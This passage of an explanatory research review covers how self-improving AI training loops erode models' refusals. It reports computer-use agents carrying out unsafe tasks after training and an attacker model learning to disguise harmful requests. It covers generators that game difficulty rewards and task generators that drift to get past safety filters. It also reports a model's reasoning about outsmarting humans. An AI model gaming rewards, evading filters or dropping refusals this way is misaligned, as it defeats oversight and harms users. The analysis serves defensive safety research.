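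To see when safety declines, Shao and colleagues also ran the loop themselves for 200 steps on the two 7B models, testing them on HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety trended downward during training, and they concluded that the damage accumulates gradually. A single score on 400 questions has a sampling error of about 2.4 points, so the long trend is more reliable than the difference between neighbouring tests. A gradual decline makes repeated tests more useful for deciding when to halt a run.

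AgentGen generates environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on attempts at those tasks. Its starting model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Shao and colleagues found that the agent's rate of safe behaviour also fell on the 2,000 cases of Agent-SafetyBench, where the model acts through software tools.

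### SEAgent: a computer-use agent

SEAgent operates ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It starts from UI-TARS-7B-DPO, and a curriculum generator sets it exploration tasks that get harder as it improves. SEAgent is closer to an open-ended loop than AgentGen, because the agent's current abilities affect what it practises next.

Shao and colleagues tested SEAgent on 140 of the 492 tasks in RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. In some tasks the user asks for something harmful. In others the danger is in the environment, such as a phishing website designed to steal passwords. After training, the rate at which the agent completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. It rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites and from 60.0% to 91.7% on multimedia tasks. In one multimedia task, a user wants to insert a horrific picture into a normal video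 to startle viewers. The trained agent opened an image editor and began the task. Shao and colleagues report that the initial agent explicitly refused harmful instructions.

There were exceptions. The rate stayed at zero on social media tasks and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving reCAPTCHA, a check meant to keep bots out of websites. The categories are small, and the number of scored cases seems to have changed between the two tests. In the account category, for example, the rate rose from 8.3%, which fits 1 case in 12, to 14.3%, which fits 1 in 7.

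Competence matters even more here than on HEx-PHI, because an agent that can't use a program can't do harm with it. SEAgent became far better at ordinary tasks, with its success rate rising from 13.0% to 40.5% in a code editor and from 4.4% to 31.8% in a word processor. To separate willingness from skill, Shao and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended to carry out the unsafe action. Unsafe intentions became more common in most categories, so improved skill probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

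### Did the self-generated tasks cause the loss?

A good experiment would be to train two copies of a model with the same algorithm for the same number of steps, one on tasks from the loop and the other on tasks people chose. If only the first copy stopped refusing harmful requests, the self-generated curriculum would be the cause.

Shao and colleagues ran two narrower checks on Absolute Zero. First, they read the puzzles and solutions from the training run and found only ordinary programming, with nothing explicitly harmful. Then they used every correctly solved puzzle for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, gave safe replies to 70.5% of the HarmBench requests. The figure was 63.5% after self-play and 52.25% after supervised fine-tuning on the same puzzles.

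Shao and colleagues suggest that optimisation pressure, the push to get better at the task, might be a primary cause. The comparison shows that a model can lose refusals on these puzzles without self-play. But both copies practised puzzles that the loop had written, so neither check shows whether human-written puzzles would have weakened refusals as much. Shao and colleagues also cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data eroded refusals without a self-generated curriculum. The simplest reading is that these loops share a known weakness of further training. An open-ended loop could make it worse, since the training has no fixed end and nobody selects the data.

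The choice of starting models also limits the result. All four Qwen models in the table are base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse, so they had fewer refusals to lose. A thoroughly safety-trained model might keep its refusals better, or it might lose more of them. AgentGen's starting model is a better test of this, but it is only one model.

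It is also unclear how model size affects these losses. Models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, or weights, are small by 2026 standards, and the Absolute Zero results show no consistent trend between those two sizes. The 14B version lost more than the 7B version on every test among the general models, but less on every test among the Coder models.

### Attempts at repair

After an Absolute Zero run ended, Shao and colleagues briefly trained the 7B general model to prefer the safer answer in each of 1,000 pairs. Its HarmBench score had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5% during the loop, and this safety training raised it to 62.75%, restoring 13 of the 18 safe replies it had lost. However, this model had the smallest HarmBench loss, and a single round of safety training at the end doesn't show what would happen if the loop started again. The method also needs safety data from outside the loop.

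Other self-improving agents keep their weights fixed and store notes about past work, which they read before the next task. Researchers can use these agents to test larger models that initially refuse most harmful requests, although the agents are not open-ended training loops. One coding agent, built on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder, refused 99.4% of the harmful requests in RedCode-Gen at first. It then spent three rounds collecting strategies from 50 software problems. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%. The new prompt also encouraged the agent to use its past strategies to complete the task, which may explain some of the drop.

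When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision, its refusal rate rose to 66.9%, but most of the earlier drop in refusals remained. Its success rate on the software problems stayed at 60%.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) applies the before-and-after approach to agents that browse simulated websites or carry out household tasks. The household agents practice on a curated set of harmless tasks and are then tested on a separate set of harmful instructions. The study describes its results as safety degradation. Because people chose the practice tasks, it offers evidence about how experience affects an agent but can't isolate the effect of a self-generated curriculum.

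### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues reported a different kind of warning sign, which they called the "uh-oh moment", in their own Absolute Zero experiments. At step 132 of training, a version built on Llama-3.1-8B generated written reasoning for a new puzzle. The reasoning included a plan to design a ludicrously convoluted function, and the stated aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

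The wording is alarming, but the model's instructions explain much of it. They described the exercise as an IQ test and called for a puzzle that would demand deep reasoning from a "test subject", so the model was supposed to outsmart somebody. Zhao and colleagues mention several worrying passages but print only this one, and a single passage can't show whether training made such reasoning more common. To find out, researchers would have to count similar passages before and after training. Shao and colleagues' tests don't answer the question either, because they covered the Qwen versions and not this one.

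### Self-RedTeam: a loop that rewards safety

Self-play can also make models safer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites seed requests, disguising harmful ones to get past the defender's refusals and making harmless ones look suspicious. The defender then replies, and a separate judge model labels each request and reply.

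The attacker wins points if the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request, and the defender wins points for avoiding both. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. Both roles update the same network, and extra training on ordinary conversations helps keep the model useful. The 26,000 seed requests come from an existing dataset, so the subject matter is more constrained than in Absolute Zero.

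Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a simplified version of the game, in which refusal always scores zero and an unsafe reply scores below zero. If some request drew an unsafe reply, the attacker would use it, and the defender could do better by refusing. So at an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender replies safely to every request. However, the judge determines what counts as safe, and, as with PAIRED, real training may never reach an equilibrium.

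They trained five models, including a Llama model whose refusals had been removed beforehand. The table shows percentages before and after training. Lower is safer in the first two columns, and higher is more helpful in the last.

| Starting model | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Compliance with harmless requests, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 |
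| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 |

These figures are for disguised requests. The three Qwen models improved on all nine tests of how they handle harmful requests. The ordinary Llama model improved on eight but got slightly worse on the ninth, StrongREJECT, where its refusal rate fell from 97.1% to 95.8%. Both Llama models also lost some general ability to follow instructions. X-Teaming, an automated attack that works over several turns, still succeeded 80% of the time against the trained 7B Qwen model, down from 88%.

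Unlike the Absolute Zero tests, this study includes a comparison with fixed tasks. Liu and colleagues trained another copy of the 14B model only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks, with the same kind of extra conversation training. It gave harmful replies to 50.5% of the disguised WildJailbreak requests, compared with 37.2% for the self-play model. On another set of attacks, DAN, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%. In this setting, tasks that changed with the learner generally made it safer than fixed ones did. The result probably differs from Absolute Zero's because that loop rewards correct puzzle answers, while this one rewards safe replies.

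The same training also teaches the model to attack. Liu and colleagues compared its attacks with those of a model trained only to attack a fixed defender. The attacker-only model used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play model used no tactic in more than 30%. The original model was also worse at predicting the wording of the self-play attacks than that of the attacker-only model's attacks.

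During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell only because the defender improved. The attacker could still have become more dangerous to other models, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse its attacks against less secure ones. Both roles share one set of weights, so the safer defender and the more inventive attacker are the same model under different instructions. A test for an unsafe skill would give the trained model the attacker's instructions, have it attack models outside the loop, and compare its results with those of the same model before self-play.

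## How reliably can a model screen generated tasks?

Task filters are meant to catch generated tasks that train a hazardous skill. A filter probably would not have prevented a less direct harm, the decline in Absolute Zero's refusals, because Shao and colleagues found nothing explicitly harmful in its puzzles. A loop can produce far more tasks than people can read, so the obvious filter is another language model. Its reliability depends on how much of each task it reads, and its usefulness also depends on how rare hazardous tasks are.

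### What a filter can read

Before training starts, a filter can read the task's description, the code of its environment, the reward function and the success test. Once a learner has tried the task, the filter can also examine recordings of the attempts.

The description is the easiest part to read, but it can be badly misleading. In one of the OMNI-EPIC tasks that Faldor and colleagues published, the described task is to push a cube into a target zone. The reward code uses a quantity whose name suggests the distance from the cube to the zone, but it computes the distance from the robot to the zone. The code rewards the robot for reducing this distance, and adds 5 points for every step on which the distance is smaller than the zone's radius. The robot can therefore collect the points by driving into the zone without the cube. The success test contains the same error, so it would count the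 task as solved.

A mismatch between a task's description and its reward code is harmless when a toy robot parks in the wrong place, but it could hide a hazard in another task. Suppose the description tells an agent to restore a server's settings, while the code rewards it whenever a protected file changes. The agent would then practise getting round file permissions. A filter that checked only the description would admit the task, and so might one that checked the code but relied on its function and variable names.

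Some mismatches don't show up in the task at all. A similar cube task from the same run measures the right distance, but the robot also earns 1 point for every step it stays on the platform. The episode ends when the cube enters the zone, which pays a single bonus of 10. Let $V$ be the reward for the final push, and let $\gamma = 0.997$ be the discount factor, the weight that the learner gives to reward one step later. Waiting for one step before the push is worth $1+\gamma V$, so waiting is better whenever

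$$1 + 0.997\,V > V, \quad\text{that is, } V < 333.$$

The final push earns about 11 points plus a little for movement. Unless time is about to run out, the learner earns the most by bringing the cube to the edge of the zone and stalling. The discount factor is one of the learner's training settings, so a filter needs those settings to find the problem.

Recordings can reveal a shortcut that nobody noticed in the code. However, an untrained learner may not have found the shortcut yet, and a few recordings can miss rare behaviour. If a learner does something dangerous in 1% of its attempts, there is a 92% chance that eight recordings won't show it ($0.99^8 \approx 0.92$).

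A model also has to interpret the recordings correctly. Faldor and colleagues gave a vision-language model one snapshot per second of the recording, along with the task's description and code, and asked it whether the robot had succeeded. In preliminary tests in 2024, the model wasn't accurate enough to use, though newer models may well do better.

### The checks in existing loops

Absolute Zero's blocklist has 15 entries. Some protect the host machine, such as `subprocess`, which lets a program start other programs, and `os.environ`, which exposes the machine's settings. Others, such as `random` and `time`, are probably there because a valid puzzle must give the same output every time it runs. Zhao and colleagues recommend a separate execution service for running the code more safely.

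If the list were used to screen for unsafe skills, it would reject some safe puzzles and admit some unsafe ones. It rejects a puzzle that uses the `calendar` package to work out a weekday, but it would admit one that simulates a computer worm spreading through a network, as long as the program used only lists and numbers. The list also doesn't apply to the short message that accompanies an induction puzzle. Zhao and colleagues place no constraint on that message, so it could contain anything the model can write.

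OMNI-EPIC mentions safety only in the generator's prompt, which includes an instruction to make sure that its designs "pose no harm to humans" and fit human values. No later step checks whether the generator complied.

The interest check isn't a safeguard either. Under its prompt, a task counts as interesting if it meets any one of five criteria, which are being novel, surprising, fun to watch, hard enough for the robot, or useful. In the run described earlier, the check rejected only one of 23 tasks, though this could mean either that the generator was good or that the check was lenient.

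The study of OMNI-EPIC's success test gives some idea of how far to trust checks that models write. Faldor and colleagues showed 50 participants videos of the robot with the matching task descriptions and asked whether the robot had completed the task. The participants' answers matched the test's results 72.7% of the time. This is discouraging for safety screening, because it is much easier to judge whether a robot has reached a platform than whether practising a task will make the robot dangerous.

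The single agreement figure doesn't distinguish false successes from false failures, and it depends on the mix of videos. If people judged 70% of the videos to be successes, a test that always returned "success" would agree with them 70% of the time. The participants could also be wrong, since a short video doesn't always show what happened. Designers of a safety filter should measure its miss rate (the share of hazardous tasks it admits) separately from its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless tasks it rejects).

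### Building a safety judge

A safety judge is a model trained to read a task and admit or reject it. Its developers start with a written policy listing which skills are hazardous and which similar ones are acceptable. A policy might allow tasks about finding a bug in a supplied program but forbid those about taking over a networked machine.

The developers then need labelled examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model generate much of the training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Their classifiers screen chatbot conversations, but the same method could work for tasks. The most useful examples might be pairs of tasks with the same description but different reward code, one harmless and one hazardous, because a judge couldn't label both correctly from the description alone.

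Reasoning before giving a verdict probably helps the judge. OMNI-EPIC's interest check already prompts the model to give an explanation followed by "yes" or "no". A safety judge could first work out which behaviour would earn the most reward, then compare it with the description, and only then apply the policy. Sheth and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models can assess compliance with a policy if they reason for long enough. People can also check the written reasoning, although a plausible explanation might not be the real cause of the verdict.

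Finally, the developers choose a threshold. Suppose the judge estimates that a task is hazardous with probability $p$. If admitting a hazardous task costs $c_m$ and rejecting a harmless one costs $c_f$, rejection has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}.$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should reject any task with more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. This only works if the judge's probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 1% of the tasks it rates at 1% are hazardous. Somebody also has to estimate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which is difficult when the harm depends on what the learner does months later.

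### What error rates can we expect?

The best measurements come from classifiers that protect chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested theirs on 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to get dangerous information out of a Claude model. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, so the classifiers missed about one in twenty of the attacks that would have worked. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

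I would expect a judge of training tasks to do worse, for several reasons.

Most requests in ordinary traffic are far from the forbidden subjects, which keeps false alarms low. But a loop that trains a programming agent may generate thousands of tasks about passwords, permissions and crashes, many of which would be harmless but hard to distinguish from hazardous ones.

The miss rates also come from attacks that people already knew how to construct. An open-ended loop is supposed to move beyond what its designers have seen, and Sheth and colleagues argue that oversight will have to adapt as it does. They suggest using language models to judge risk in such systems but don't report any error rates. The generator may also learn which tasks get past the judge, which would make a miss rate measured before the run too low.

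More fundamentally, a chatbot's classifier looks for dangerous content in a request or reply, whereas a task judge has to predict what a learner will be able to do after practising. The dangerous part may not appear in the task's text.

Designers can measure a judge's miss rate in their own loop by planting tasks they know are hazardous. They need a fair number, because even if the judge catches all 60 of the tasks they plant, its true miss rate could be as high as 5% at the 95% confidence level. The planted tasks also cover only the hazards that somebody thought of. If the designers update the judge during the run, they have to repeat the measurement, because the earlier results apply only to the previous version.

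### Why rare hazards cause so many false alarms

When hazardous tasks are rare, even a judge with low error rates can flag mostly harmless ones. For example, a loop might write 100,000 tasks, of which 100 are hazardous. A judge that catches 95% of the hazardous tasks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones would flag 95 hazardous tasks and 1,998 harmless ones.

It catches 95 hazardous tasks and lets 5 through. There are 99,900 harmless tasks, and 2% of them is 1,998. The judge therefore flags 2,093 tasks in total, of which 95, or 4.5%, are hazardous. More generally, if a share $\pi$ of all tasks is hazardous, and the judge catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the hazardous share of the flagged tasks is

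$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The next table applies the formula to other judges, with the same 100 hazardous tasks in 100,000. The false-alarm rates of 0.38% and 0.05% are the chatbot figures from above, and the other numbers are invented.

| Hazardous tasks caught | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Hazardous tasks admitted | Total flagged | Hazardous share of flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
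| 99% | 10% | 1 | 10,089 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 2% | 5 | 2,093 | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.38% | 5 | 475 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 5 | 145 | 66% |

Whether it is acceptable for only 4.5% of flagged tasks to be hazardous depends on what happens to the flagged tasks. If the loop discards them, the designers lose only about 2% of their harmless tasks, but the false alarms won't be spread evenly, and the judge might remove almost everything in one useful area, such as computer security. If people review the flagged tasks instead, they will read about 21 harmless ones for every hazardous one.

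The 5 admitted tasks may have a larger effect than one would expect from so few, because a loop can reuse them. In Absolute Zero, each prompt for a new deduction or abduction puzzle includes six randomly chosen earlier puzzles of the same type, and the loop sends 64 such prompts per step for each type. If every proposal is valid, a hazardous puzzle that is in the archive from the start should appear in about 30 prompts over a run of 500 steps, and each time the model could write a similar one.

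Running a strong judge on every task takes a lot of compute, so Sheth and colleagues suggest that a lighter monitor screen everything and pass doubtful cases to a more capable one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a similar two-stage design. Suppose the lighter monitor catches 98 of the 100 hazardous tasks and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, and the judge from the worked example then checks the flagged tasks. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the judge flags about 93 hazardous tasks and 200 harmless ones, so nearly a third of the final list is hazardous. However, 7 hazardous tasks get through, compared with 5 when the judge checks every task.

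That improvement disappears if both stages wrongly flag the same harmless tasks. In the worst case, all 1,998 of the judge's false alarms are among the tasks the monitor passes on. The final list is then as long as before, and only about 4.5% of the tasks on it are hazardous. The two-stage design would still save computation, but reviewers would have just as much work.

### Shared blind spots

Related mistakes are an even bigger problem for misses. Designers might hope to catch more hazards by using two judges and rejecting a task if either one flags it. If each judge misses a share $m$ of hazardous tasks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

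$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

If each judge misses 5% of hazardous tasks ($m = 0.05$) and their misses are unrelated, the pair would let through 0.25% of them. In runs with 100 hazardous tasks each, that is an average of one task every four runs. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the pair would let through 2.6 tasks per run. With a correlation of 1, it would let through 5, the same as a single judge.

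Different models' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. The study did not test safety judgments, so these numbers may not carry over to them.

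A generator that doesn't recognise a task as hazardous won't avoid writing it, and a single judge with similar training data may not recognise the hazard either. The judge would then do worst on the hazardous tasks that the generator produces by accident. OMNI-EPIC sensibly uses models from different developers, with Claude 3 Opus as the generator and GPT-4o as the interest check. But both models learned from large collections of human text and may have some of the same gaps.

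Having Absolute Zero's single network also screen its own puzzles seems like a bad idea. In Shao and colleagues' tests, one Absolute Zero model almost entirely stopped refusing requests for malicious software. A network that no longer recognises such requests, or recognises them and complies anyway, would make a poor judge. The judge should at least be a separate model whose weights don't change with the learner's.

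Designers can also use checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment. A program can list every file and network address that a task accesses, or run the task with a simple scripted agent that ignores the description and pursues reward. Running such an agent would quickly show that the robot in the first cube task can score without touching the cube. These checks also miss some problems, but they are less likely to miss the same ones as the judge.

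### Tasks that no label settles

This arithmetic assumes that each task is either hazardous or harmless, but for many tasks the correct label depends on facts that aren't in the task.

In Absolute Zero's abduction puzzles, for example, the learner must find an input that makes a program produce a given output. This is harmless reasoning practice if the program sorts a list, but if it checks a licence key and the required output is "accepted", the learner practises defeating the check, a skill useful to both security testers and software pirates. The two puzzles have the same form, and many programs fall between them, such as one that validates a made-up product code.

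Whether a task is safe to train on depends partly on facts outside the task, so a better judge wouldn't remove the uncertainty in its label. Two experts who agree about everything in the task could still label it differently because one expects the learner to be released only to vetted security researchers and the other expects a public release. The label also depends on what the learner can already do and how many similar tasks it has practised. Ten licence-key puzzles might teach it nothing new, but ten thousand might teach it a great deal. When labels are this uncertain, a judge's measured miss rate partly depends on whose opinion the testers used.

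The judge could instead report which skill a task exercises and how directly, leaving the decision to a rule that takes the rest of the run into account. Such a rule might admit licence-key puzzles up to a fixed number, keep them out of the archive so that no new tasks are derived from them, and send any beyond the limit to a person. Someone would still have to choose the limit and test the learner to see whether the limit was too high. The rule would also miss hazardous skills that the learner picks up from tasks with no obvious connection to them.

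## What happens when the task generator adapts to the filter?

The error rates above apply to a judge screening a fixed set of tasks. In an open-ended loop, the filter's decisions help determine which tasks the generator writes next, so a miss rate measured at the start may be wrong a few rounds later. How the miss rate changes depends partly on how the designers connect the filter to the generator.

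### Three ways to connect them

Let $u(x)$ be the reward the generator would earn for task $x$ without a filter, such as Absolute Zero's reward for puzzles that the learner only sometimes solves. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the filter admits the task and 0 if it rejects it. Designers can silently discard rejected tasks, give them zero reward, or subtract a penalty $\lambda$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{discard:}\quad & r(x) = u(x) \ \text{ if } F(x)=1, \text{ and no update otherwise}\\
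\text{zero reward:}\quad & r(x) = F(x)\,u(x)\\
\text{penalty:}\quad & r(x) = F(x)\,u(x) - \lambda\,(1-F(x))
\end{aligned}$$

*Skill Self-Play* uses zero reward. If $v$ is the learner's success rate on a task, the generator earns

$$r(x) = \mathbb{1}[x \text{ is valid}]\cdot\left(1 - 2\left|v - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|\right).$$

The generator earns a reward of 1 for a valid task if the learner succeeds half the time, 0.5 if it succeeds a quarter of the time, and 0 if it always or never succeeds. To be valid, a task built from a skill in the library must have the right format and pass that skill's own checks. The learner's most common answer over several attempts must also match the generator's answer. These checks all test quality, and a safety check would be another factor multiplied into the reward.

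The same system subtracts a penalty of 1 when a program can't parse the generator's output, so one loop can combine several of these methods. *CompassPlay* gives a fixed penalty to coding tasks outside its difficulty range, but for theorem proving it drops such tasks from the generator's training batch.

The choice affects what the generator learns from a rejection. *Skill Self-Play* trains its generator with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each proposal an advantage equal to its reward minus the group average. Training makes proposals with positive advantages more likely. Suppose the generator proposes a group of four tasks, and the filter admits three, each with a reward of 0.5, and rejects one.

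| Method | Reward for rejected task | Advantage of each admitted task | Advantage of rejected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | none | 0 | none |
| Zero reward | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| Penalty of 1 | −1 | +0.375 | −1.125 |

GRPO then divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which makes the last two rows identical, at about +0.58 and −1.73. In this example, zero reward discourages rejected tasks as strongly as a penalty does. The penalty matters more when the admitted tasks earn different rewards. The gap between admitted and rejected tasks then outweighs the differences among admitted ones, so the generator learns mainly to get tasks admitted.

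### Adaptation without intent

A generator can adapt to a filter just because the loop copies the tasks that survive. The generator doesn't need a representation of the filter or a goal of getting past it.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 tasks in each of two hazardous families, and the filter lets through 5% of the first family and 50% of the second. Then 50 tasks survive from the first and 500 from the second. If the next round consists of copies of the survivors, the second family makes up 500/550, or 91%, of the hazardous tasks.

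| | Family that passes 5% of the time | Family that passes 50% of the time | Pass rate among all hazardous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 27.5% |
| After one round | 9% | 91% | 45.9% |
| After two rounds | 1% | 99% | 49.6% |

The filter hasn't changed, but it now misses almost half of the hazardous tasks instead of about a quarter. More generally, if the pass rate $q$ varies between families with mean $\bar q$ and variance $\text{Var}(q)$, one round of copying raises the mean to

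$$\bar q + \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\bar q}.$$

The variance can't be negative, so copying alone never lowers the pass rate, and it raises the rate whenever the filter misses some families more often than others. Real loops also modify the tasks they copy, which could produce new families that pass more than 50% of the time.

The filter may still reduce the number of hazardous tasks. Suppose 1% of the generator's tasks are hazardous at the start, split equally between the two families, and the filter admits 98% of harmless tasks. Hazardous tasks then make up 0.28% of admitted tasks in the first round and 0.067% in the third. Designers who assumed a constant 27.5% miss rate would expect 0.022% in the third round, a third of the true figure.

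That decline assumes the loop copies every survivor equally often. A loop that favours tasks near the limit of the learner's ability might copy hazardous tasks more, for instance because the learner has already mastered most of the harmless ones. If each hazardous survivor gets three times as many copies as a harmless one, the easily missed family grows by a factor of about 1.5 per round relative to harmless tasks ($0.5 \times 3 / 0.98$). It would rise from 0.5% of the generator's output to 26% after ten rounds. These numbers are invented, but they show that the outcome depends on both how much the loop rewards hazardous tasks and how many the filter catches.

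### Why silent discarding can have the same effect

The two-family calculation doesn't involve rewards. If the loop discards rejected tasks but uses admitted ones as examples for the generator, the examples come increasingly from families the filter misses. A language model tends to write tasks like its examples, so its output shifts toward those families even if nobody updates its weights.

In many loops, tasks that score well or pass a filter influence later tasks. *Skill Self-Play* turns high-scoring tasks into new skills, about 20 per round, and these skills guide later tasks. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model writes and solves optimisation problems. Each problem must pass a success-rate filter to enter a buffer that helps shape later ones.

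The generator can also adapt to the filter through weights it shares with the learner, as in Absolute Zero. In one *CompassPlay* run, the generator gets no reward, but its proposals still come from weights that change as the learner trains.

Designers would need a separate, frozen generator whose examples don't depend on the filter's decisions to prevent all of this feedback. Putting rejected tasks back among the examples would be a poor solution because it would prompt the generator with hazardous tasks. A fixed set of human-approved examples would be safer, but the loop could no longer build new tasks from its own discoveries, which is the main reason for having an archive.

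### Faults that trained generators develop

Generators rewarded for difficulty have exploited weaknesses in that reward. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write theorems for a learner to prove. When the generator's reward depended only on the learner's success rate, over 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the target problems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. This generator gave the learner far more solvable problems, but they helped the learner less with the target problems. The fault became prominent only after about 4 million attempts, so a short trial could have missed it.

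*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes the same tendency towards artificially complex theorems and proposes a diversity measure to counter it.

In programming, a task can be difficult because it has no stable answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) removed the check that a program runs and gives the same output twice. The generator then produced programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Even when Python marked the learner's answers, the learner's accuracy fell from about 14% before training to 0.2%. With the check in place, the same method reached 71%.

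Other rewards have different weaknesses. *CompassPlay* rewards a task if training on it would push the learner's weights in the same direction as training on a reference problem. In theorem proving, the generator could see the reference problem in its prompt, and by iteration 75, 96% of the tasks eligible for reward were near-copies of it. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept the share of near-copies below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports rarer cases, mainly in smaller models, where tasks pass automated checks but are poor training material.

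Formal verification removes some of these weaknesses. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses mathematical proofs to check Rust programs, and describes the resulting reward as impossible to exploit. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that practising on the task is harmless, so a safety filter for open-ended tasks will probably have to rely on a learned judge.

### Optimising against a learned judge

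Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They optimised language models against a learned reward model and scored the results with a separate model that stood in for human judgment. The reward model's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose and then fell.

In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of optimisation to a task generator. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a learner would solve a task in one to three of eight attempts, then rewarded the generator according to the probe's score. The probe was about 65% accurate on a test where guessing would score 50%.

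The generator improved at writing programming puzzles for a 3-billion-parameter learner, with the share in the intended difficulty range rising from 10% to 20%. But the share on the most common topic, putting things in order, grew from 32% to 74%. In a separate experiment, a generator planted bugs in real software for another model to fix. The share of bugs that were too hard rose from 16.8% to 54.9%, while the share in the intended range rose only from 21.8% to 26.6%. That experiment was a single run, but it shows how a generator can overshoot the intended difficulty when a judge's score is only loosely related to what the designers want.

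Bailey and colleagues had better results with a frozen judge. It scored each theorem for clarity and relevance to a target problem, and they multiplied the difficulty reward by that score. Over about 200 rounds, the theorems stayed similar in length and form to the target problems. They estimated that the learner would solve 67.1% of target problems in the long run with the judge, compared with 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point gain is only slightly larger than the 1.1-point difference they say to treat with caution. They expect that a frozen judge won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a task useful will change as the learner improves. The hazard in a task may also be harder to see than convoluted wording, which is visible in the theorem itself.

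Pu and colleagues tested a leaky filter by restoring their check on programs but making it admit a fixed share of those it should have rejected. They rewarded the learner for giving the same answer repeatedly. At a 5% leak, the gap between this reward and the learner's true accuracy on its training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on validation problems of the same type barely changed. Validation accuracy then fell from 65.1% at a 20% leak to 0.4% at a 40% leak. An average over a broader set of tests did not reveal this failure, because it was still slightly above its starting value at the 40% leak.

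They attribute the collapse partly to feedback, since bad tasks that get through influence what the generator writes next. However, their leaks were random, so the generator had no particular gap in the filter to drift towards. The invalid tasks also made the learner worse at its job, which a narrow accuracy test could detect. A leak in a safety filter might not affect accuracy, in which case the learning curves would look normal.

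None of these studies measures how a safety filter's miss rate changes inside an open-ended loop, and possibly no published experiment does. In Self-RedTeam, described earlier, an attacker adapts to a defender, but the results measure the defender's replies, not the judge's errors. Given the evidence from other filters, it is reasonable to expect a generator to adapt to a safety filter, but that evidence gives little indication of how quickly or how much. Researchers could measure this by planting several families of hazardous tasks, training the generator with each of the three reward methods, and having independent reviewers label the admitted tasks at regular intervals.

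### Remedies and their costs

**A judge outside the loop.** Designers can run a second judge whose verdicts don't affect rewards, training tasks or the archive. Yang and colleagues warn that generators, learners and evaluators can adapt to one another while performance on independent measures stagnates or declines. An outside judge can reveal this, whereas the filter's own statistics are ambiguous. In the two-family example, the filter rejects 72.5% of hazardous tasks at the start and about 50% after two rounds. Designers who saw only the number of rejections might conclude that the generator was writing safer tasks.

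Wolf and colleagues evaluated their generator this way, by running the learner on its tasks and ignoring the probe's score. The second judge requires extra computation, although having it check only a sample of tasks reduces the amount. It may also miss the same problems as the filter, and it gradually loses its independence if designers adjust the loop whenever it flags one.

Designers could instead put both judges in the reward and use the lower score. When Wolf and colleagues did this with two probes and a 7-billion-parameter learner, the most common topic's share of tasks fell from 67% to 54%, and the share of tasks in the intended difficulty range fell from 12.6% to 9.8%. For the smaller learner, the most common topic's share fell only from 74% to 69%, which is within the variation between runs.

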